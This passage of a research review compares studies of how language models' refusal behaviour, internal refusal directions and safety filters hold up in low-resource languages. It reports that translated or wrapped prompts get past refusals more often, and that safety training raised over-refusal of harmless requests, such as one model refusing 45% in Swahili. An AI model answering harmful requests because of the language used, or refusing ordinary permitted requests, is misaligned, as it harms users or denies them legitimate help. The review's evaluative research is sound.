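*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* comes close to the opposite conclusion. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili versions of Do-Not-Answer, an English safety set. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each prompt and then wrote a localized version. The researchers compared the models' internal states rather than their answers because they considered model judges too unreliable in these languages. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly at layer 16.

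For each language ℓ, they calculated an arrow from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one and measured how much of the English arrow it recovered:

retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A value of 100% means harmful prompts are as far along the English arrow as they are in English, and 0% means they are no distance along it. A negative value means they lie slightly in the harmless direction. In the invented example, language A retains (6×8 + 8×0)/100, or 48%, and language B retains (6×3 + 8×4)/100, or 50%. The table gives the results for the literal translations.

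| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and native speakers who read the models' answers also thought Llama was comparatively good at refusing in Swahili. Even in that case, the cosine with the English arrow was only 0.46.

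Localizing the prompts barely changed the direction of the arrows. Within each language, the arrows for literal and localized prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. The paper suggests that the models encode the harmful concepts in both versions but fail to connect them to refusal.

The main problem with these measurements is the choice of safe prompts. The harmful prompts are mostly versions of Do-Not-Answer, but the safe ones come from unrelated collections: a prompt-safety dataset for English, a corpus of English–Twi sentence pairs for Twi, and general instruction data for the other three languages. An arrow from one collection to another reflects every difference between them, including topic, length and format. Suppose harmful Twi prompts lie at (6, 8), as in English, but the safe Twi sentences average (6, 6) because they are not written as requests. The arrow is then (0, 2)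 and the retained component is 16%, even though the model represents harmful prompts identically in both languages.

The same choice could explain much of why the arrows for literal and localized prompts are nearly identical. Both start from the same safe average. If that average is far from both sets of prompts for reasons unrelated to harm, the arrows will point in almost the same direction regardless of what localizing does.

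The evidence that the models understood the prompts is also thin. The paper's clearest example is Mistral's answer to a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. The main text says the model plainly understood, but the native speaker's note beside the example says Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had a limited understanding of the localized one.

As a check on behaviour, the researchers estimated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1% for both kinds of prompt. The estimates don't match the internal measurements very well. Hausa had the highest probability, nearly 4% for localized prompts, despite having some of the weakest retained components, while Swahili's was about 0.2%. The probabilities are low partly because some models answered in the wrong language or in gibberish.

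LoDNA's results cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. According to the paper, developers don't specifically train models of this size for safety in African languages. Larger models may represent Hausa or Twi quite differently.

### Eighteen languages in four tiers

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used better-matched harmless prompts in *Minionese*. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and gave each a harmless twin by changing only the harmful phrase. For example, a letter inciting violence became a letter encouraging peace. They then translated both sets with Google Translate.

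| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. On plain translations, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of prompts in tier 1 and over 70% in the lower two tiers. These figures include deflections as well as harmful answers.

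To test whether the models represented harm internally, Ifebi and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use only a model's internal states, to distinguish harmful prompts from their harmless twins. In tiers 1 to 3, the probes scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 85% of the time. Yet in tier 3, the models often failed to refuse prompts whose harmfulness a probe could detect. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers, so the models may have barely represented the harm there.

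Ifebi and colleagues also compared the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in each language with the one in English. The angle between them was 40 to 65 degrees for tier 1 languages and 85 to 90 degrees for tier 4 languages. At 90 degrees, moving along one direction produces no movement along the other. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact in low-resource languages but receives too little input to trigger it.

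The angles alone don't establish this. Language A's arrow in the invented example is 53 degrees from the English one, which would be normal for tier 1, where the models usually refuse. Noise also pushes the angles towards 90 degrees, because each probe learns thousands of weights from only 385 pairs of prompts. Two probes trained on separate halves of the English data would show how large an angle noise produces by itself.

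A more direct measurement supports a limited form of universality. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five directions that might separate harmful from harmless prompts and measured the average gap between the two kinds of prompt along each. Only the main direction worked well across languages. The gap along it averaged 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. In tier 4 languages, it was close to zero in all three models.

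One result doesn't fit their explanation well. Across languages, the strength of the harm signal correlated positively with the strength of the refusal signal in Qwen (0.53), but negatively in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). If a stronger harm signal simply produced a stronger refusal signal, the correlation should be positive in all three models.

The Swahili results are also hard to reconcile. Minionese found a near-zero gap along the main direction in all three models, including the Llama model in which LoDNA found its one sizeable signal. The two studies used different prompts, layers and harmless comparisons. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic, which is consistent with LoDNA's finding that the model handles Swahili better than Amharic. But LoDNA's mismatched safe prompts make its figure of 27% unreliable, and Minionese's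 uncorrected translations may have weakened its signal.

### Can all three results hold?

These findings are mostly compatible because the studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues changed the models' internal states to see what controls refusal. The other two studies measured where ordinary prompts lie within the models' internal states, without changing those states. The English refusal direction could therefore control refusal in Twi even if harmful Twi prompts rarely activate it.

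In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found both patterns in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. She repeated the universality tests in Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model did not refuse.

| Language | Unchanged model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
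| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

At the layer she used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01. LoDNA's method would have found almost nothing there. Yet adding the English direction more than halved the share of Bashkir prompts that the model didn't refuse, so the model could refuse in Bashkir, but the prompts hadn't triggered refusal. This does not prove that the model had recognised the harm, since adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests.

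Ivanova also found that the Bashkir arrow was closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, later than layer 30, which she used for the main comparison. The Tajik arrow was closest at layers 20 to 25. A low value at a single layer, such as LoDNA's layer 16, may therefore mean that the signal is at other layers.

In Ivanova's test, removing the Bashkir refusal direction had almost no effect on refusals in English, which counts against Wang and colleagues' statement that transfer appeared to be independent of a language's resource level. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of Belarusian prompts that the model did not refuse from 25% to 72%, so Ivanova's own conclusion, that directions from languages with very weak refusal do not reliably affect any language, is also too strong. She tested only one model, and she checked the Bashkir translations using her knowledge of Russian and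 Turkish.

The studies disagree more seriously about whether models recognise harm in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues say that models usually do. They calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and found that in the other 13 languages, harmful prompts still scored higher along it than harmless ones, even where the models rarely refused. The scores for harmful prompts had shifted downwards, much as in language B.

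Balani and Panda object in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) that this test is too easy. Its harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a model could tell them apart by topic or style. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless instructions and then with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table gives some results for Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

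| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the probe could distinguish a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe, but could barely distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording. Aya Expanse showed the same pattern. If this is right, a model that refused more readily in Amharic would also refuse many harmless questions.

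Bad translation could still account for part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how much of the original text survived. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about the same, but the drop was 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, XSTest prompts often depend on a single word, and this kind of score can miss a single mistranslated verb, as in MultiJail's Bengali request about a car.

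How models divide text into tokens may matter too. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with about one in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda controlled for this, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, although nine languages are too few to separate the two causes. Hindi is an exception, since Qwen splits it about as finely as Amharic but refusal weakens much less in Hindi.

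The cause also seems to vary between models. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to flag harmful prompts in low-resource languages, added the refusal direction whenever it flagged one, and looked at the harmful prompts that the models still answered. For Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model answered even with the direction added. This seems to conflict with Minionese's conclusion that the same Qwen model has an intact refusal mechanism that only lacks input, although Aziz and colleagues may have added too little of the direction.

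## Does safety training or filtering in more languages close the gap?

Safety training in more languages nearly closes the gap on translated benchmarks. Training on refusals in 44 languages cut the rate of harmful answers from 10–22% to 1–3% in three open models. But one of those models then refused many more harmless requests outside English, and all three got worse at maths. Safety filters, separate models that check messages to and from a chatbot, now cover 100 languages or more, but two of the best known still do badly on some text written by native speakers.

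### Self-Defence and its cost

In the 2023 paper that introduced MultiJail, Deng and colleagues also tested Self-Defence, a method in which a model writes and translates its own safety training data. They started with 50 English examples, 15 pairing harmful requests with safe replies and 35 pairing ordinary questions with useful answers. Translating these into MultiJail's nine other languages brought the total to 500 examples, on which they fine-tuned ChatGPT. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95% for requests sent on their own, and from 80.92% to 60.00% for requests sent with a jailbreak prompt.

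They also varied the share of safety examples and measured the effect on two general tests, one of logical inference and one of common sense. The samples were small, with about 270 harmful prompts and 180 questions per test.

| Safety examples in the training data | Safe answers, bare requests | Safe answers, with wrapper | Correct answers, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
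| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

Each increase in safety data made ChatGPT less useful. Deng and colleagues suspected this was because the safe replies were too brief, since most just declined and gave a short reason.

ChatGPT fine-tuned with 30% safety examples, the mix behind the main result, did no better against the wrapper than a version fine-tuned with none. Both did much better than the original ChatGPT, which gave safe answers to only 17.6% of wrapped prompts outside English. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions alone may therefore explain part of the headline improvement, the fall from 80.92% to 60.00%.

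*The Language Barrier* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones. According to *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on machine translations of an English dataset of human preferences. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites their work as evidence that the safety gap comes largely from uneven pretraining. If that is right, training on a few thousand refusals in Hausa will not do much for a model pretrained on very little Hausa text.

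### Refusals in 44 languages

Newer models start out better at other languages, and researchers can generate far more training data. Neuwinger and colleagues trained four open models on MSafeTemp, their collection of translated and localized template-based prompts.

The training had two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples were refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, and general instruction data made up almost three-quarters of the mix. In preference optimization, the model learns to make the better of two answers to the same prompt more likely. The researchers drew these pairs mostly from the fine-tuned model's own answers. For Apertus, 91% of the pairs favored a helpful answer to a harmless prompt over a refusal, so the second step mainly taught the model to stop refusing unnecessarily.

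The table shows each model before training, after fine-tuning and after both steps. The first two columns are averages for HarmBench prompts and their harmless counterparts in up to 60 languages. The maths scores come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems in English.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
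| Apertus 1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

The rate of harmful answers fell steeply in the three models where it had started high. In Apertus 1.5, which was already fairly safe, fine-tuning slightly raised the rate before preference optimization lowered it. The overall fall for Apertus-8B and Llama also appeared when two other judge models scored a sample of answers.

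The difference from English shrank too. Olmo's harmful-compliance rate in English fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, and its gap fell from 20.2 percentage points to 2.6. Llama's English rate fell from 9.9% to 0.2%, and its gap from 6.0 points to 1.8. But the ratio of Llama's average rate across languages to its English rate rose from 1.6 before training to about 10 afterwards. A developer could therefore truthfully report either a smaller gap or a larger one, depending on whether they used the difference or the ratio, although the ratio is unstable because Llama gave so few harmful answers in English.

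Maths scores fell by as much as 15.5 points, and preference optimization recovered hardly any of the loss. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data may be responsible. Their results from five base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, support this. After fine-tuning on the safety data alone, only one of the five lost more than a point in maths, and two gained over four points. If the same is true of finished models, better general data might avoid most of the loss.

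### A new gap in over-refusal

Before training, Olmo refused harmless requests more often in English than in other languages, on average. Afterwards, it refused them more often in the other languages. The over-refusal rate stayed at about 10% in English, while the average across all the languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Before training, Olmo was also more likely to help with harmful requests if they weren't in English.

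In an extreme case, Olmo's harmful answers in Swahili fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Olmo may be unable to distinguish harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones with similar wording. Balani and Panda found that two other models separated them poorly. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, since Llama's harmful answers in Swahili fell from 16.8% to 2.6% with almost no change in over-refusal.

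The true over-refusal rates are probably lower than these. When safety experts fluent in the languages checked a sample of MSafeTemp, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. In a sample of answers from Apertus-8B and Llama, most of the refusals that fine-tuning had added were partial or hedged. Some of the rates for individual languages are based on fewer than 30 answers.

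Llama's recovery looks much less complete on OR-Bench, a different set of harmless prompts. Its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 35.7% after fine-tuning and fell only to 24.8% after preference optimization. The judge labeled about a fifth of OR-Bench's prompts harmful, so some of those refusals were probably right, but that was equally true before the training.

Lim and colleagues found that their model refused far fewer harmless prompts when its safety training included harmless examples. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for South-East Asian languages, on Singlish text from online forums, which they put into prompt templates. After fine-tuning, they used a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. SEA-Lion refused 1.0% of the harmless test prompts when this second step included harmless prompts, and 30.6% when it did not.

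The better version gave toxic answers to 8.7% of the unsafe prompts, down from 50.5% before training, which is a fall of 83%, although the abstract gives 99%. The 8.7% may be too high, because the same model refused 99.6% of those prompts. The automatic judges must therefore have labelled at least 8.3% of its answers as both refusals and toxic. Some of these may be refusals that repeated an insult.

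### Languages the training left out

In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, refusals mostly carried over to languages absent from the training data. This matters because developers will never have good safety data in every language. The table gives average rates of harmful answers for 43 non-English languages in the training data and 16 that were left out.

| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Other languages, before → after |
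|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

But many of the 16 languages have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Apertus improved least in Hausa and Zulu, the only two African languages among the 16. Its rate fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. In the other 14 languages, its rate averaged 1.4% after training, almost as low as in the trained languages.

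Including a language in the training data did not guarantee safer answers. Amharic was included, for example, but Olmo's harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The rate may have started low because Olmo's answers were too confused to be harmful, in which case the training could have improved its command of Amharic more than its safety.

### Is English-only training enough?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compared English-only training with training in 12 European languages. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so most refusals in the results would have to come from the new training. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 59% (8B) and 68% (70B) of the test prompts.

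The researchers then used preference optimization on their own dataset, RefusEU, in which the preferred answer is always a refusal. The larger languages in the table are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, larger languages | Harmful answers, smaller languages |
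|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, English only | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Llama 70B, all 12 languages | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| Llama 8B, English only | 1.76% | 3.29% |
| Llama 8B, all 12 languages | 1.06% | 5.98% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. Their results for the 70B model fit this conclusion. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. For the 8B model, English-only training worked better than 12-language training in the smaller languages and overall, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write in the text that the 12-language version had the lowest rates for both models.

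The 12-language training also used 12 times as many examples, 34,668 compared with 2,889. The 70B model's improvement could therefore come from the extra data as well as the extra languages. Training on 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages would separate the two effects. The English examples alone cut the 70B model's rate in the smaller languages from 69% to 9%, so most of the effect transferred.

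The languages in RefusEU are fairly well supplied with text, but Neuwinger and colleagues also used MultiJail to test a public model trained on RefusEU. The model gave almost no unsafe answers in any language group, including the one with Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Its safety training may have transferred very well, or it may have learned to refuse almost anything that sounds sensitive. MultiJail can't distinguish the two because it has no matching harmless prompts, and Lim and colleagues' 30.6% result shows that training only on refusals can cause such over-refusal.

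### Filters for 100 languages

A company that uses someone else's model can't retrain it but can add a filter. The filter PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard covers 119. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, such filters rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data.

Bansal and Mishra (2025) took this approach further with CREST, a small filter that covers 100 languages after training in only 13. They grouped the 100 languages by how similarly an existing language model represented them, chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and translated an English safety dataset into those. On six translated benchmarks, the larger version of CREST averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English and 84.8 in 11 low-resource languages it was not trained on.

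The 1.6-point difference is weak evidence that the gap has closed, because the average overstates the performance of a filter that raises too many false alarms. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100. The same filter would score 66.7 on JailbreakBench, where half the prompts are harmless. CREST scored 78.1 on JailbreakBench in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, so in Thai it was barely better than flagging everything.

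Tests that native speakers wrote or checked show much larger differences for other filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a test of filters on hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as quotations that argue against it. The table gives some results for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
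|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Arabic and Hindi are both among PolyGuard's 17 languages, so official coverage is a poor guide to how well a filter works. The 8B Qwen3Guard was far better than a much smaller version at separating hateful from harmless statements in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. Both filters are meant to check requests to a chatbot rather than detect hate speech, which may explain some of the errors but not why they vary so much by language.

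*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters on African topics. It started from English queries by African professionals such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote rules for how a chatbot should respond to each query, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores for five of the filters.

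| Filter | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Seven of the eight filters did worse in the African languages. PolyGuard was the exception, but its consistency doesn't show that it works well, because a filter that flagged every conversation would have scored about 67 if half of them should have been flagged. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard also apply fixed categories of harm and were not designed to enforce rules written for a particular case.

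The gpt-oss-safeguard filters, which do accept such rules, scored above 95 in English on the same African subjects. Unfamiliar subjects therefore can't explain their lower scores in the African languages, so the remaining possible causes are the languages themselves or the translations. The 120B version's score fell by nearly 30 more points when the rules were also in an African language, and the translated rules had often scored much lower than the translated conversations in Abdullahi and colleagues' automatic checks. Keeping the rules in English looks safer for now.

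Translating messages into English before filtering them is another option. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a 2025 study in which this worked better than multilingual filters for most low-resource languages.

### When training and testing share the same translations

A filter or model can also score well by learning patterns specific to one translation system. Suppose a system always translated "hot-wire a car" as "warm up a car", an error that appears in MultiJail's Bengali version. A filter trained on its output would learn to flag questions about warming up a car, and would pass a test translated by the same system. It might then block a driver who asked how to warm up a car and miss a thief who used the ordinary Bengali expression for hot-wiring.

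Perfect translation would not remove the problem, because the training and test prompts would still share the subjects and phrasing of English benchmarks. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that they used machine translation for CREST's training data and most of its tests. The larger version of CREST scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set collected without translation, but 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set of Indian material. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added simple translations to its training data.

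Neuwinger and colleagues kept their training and test requests separate, but the same pipeline produced both. They also ran two outside tests. One uses Aya's natively written red-teaming prompts, and the other, PolygloToxicityPrompts, measures how toxic a model's continuations of naturally occurring text are. The table compares the original models with the versions given both training steps.

| Model | Harmful answers, translated HarmBench | Harmful answers, Aya | Toxic continuations, PolygloToxicityPrompts |
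|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 0.7% → 0.1% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| Apertus 1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 0.5% → 0.2% | 7.8% → 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.1% → 0.5% | 7.0% → 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 4.4% → 6.1% |

Olmo improved by 18.6 points on the translated prompts but by only 1.6 on Aya's prompts, where it had little room to improve. Toxic continuations became slightly more common in two of the four models. The three tests use different judges and measure different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But if real requests are more like Aya's prompts than the translated HarmBench ones, most users would hardly notice the improvement.
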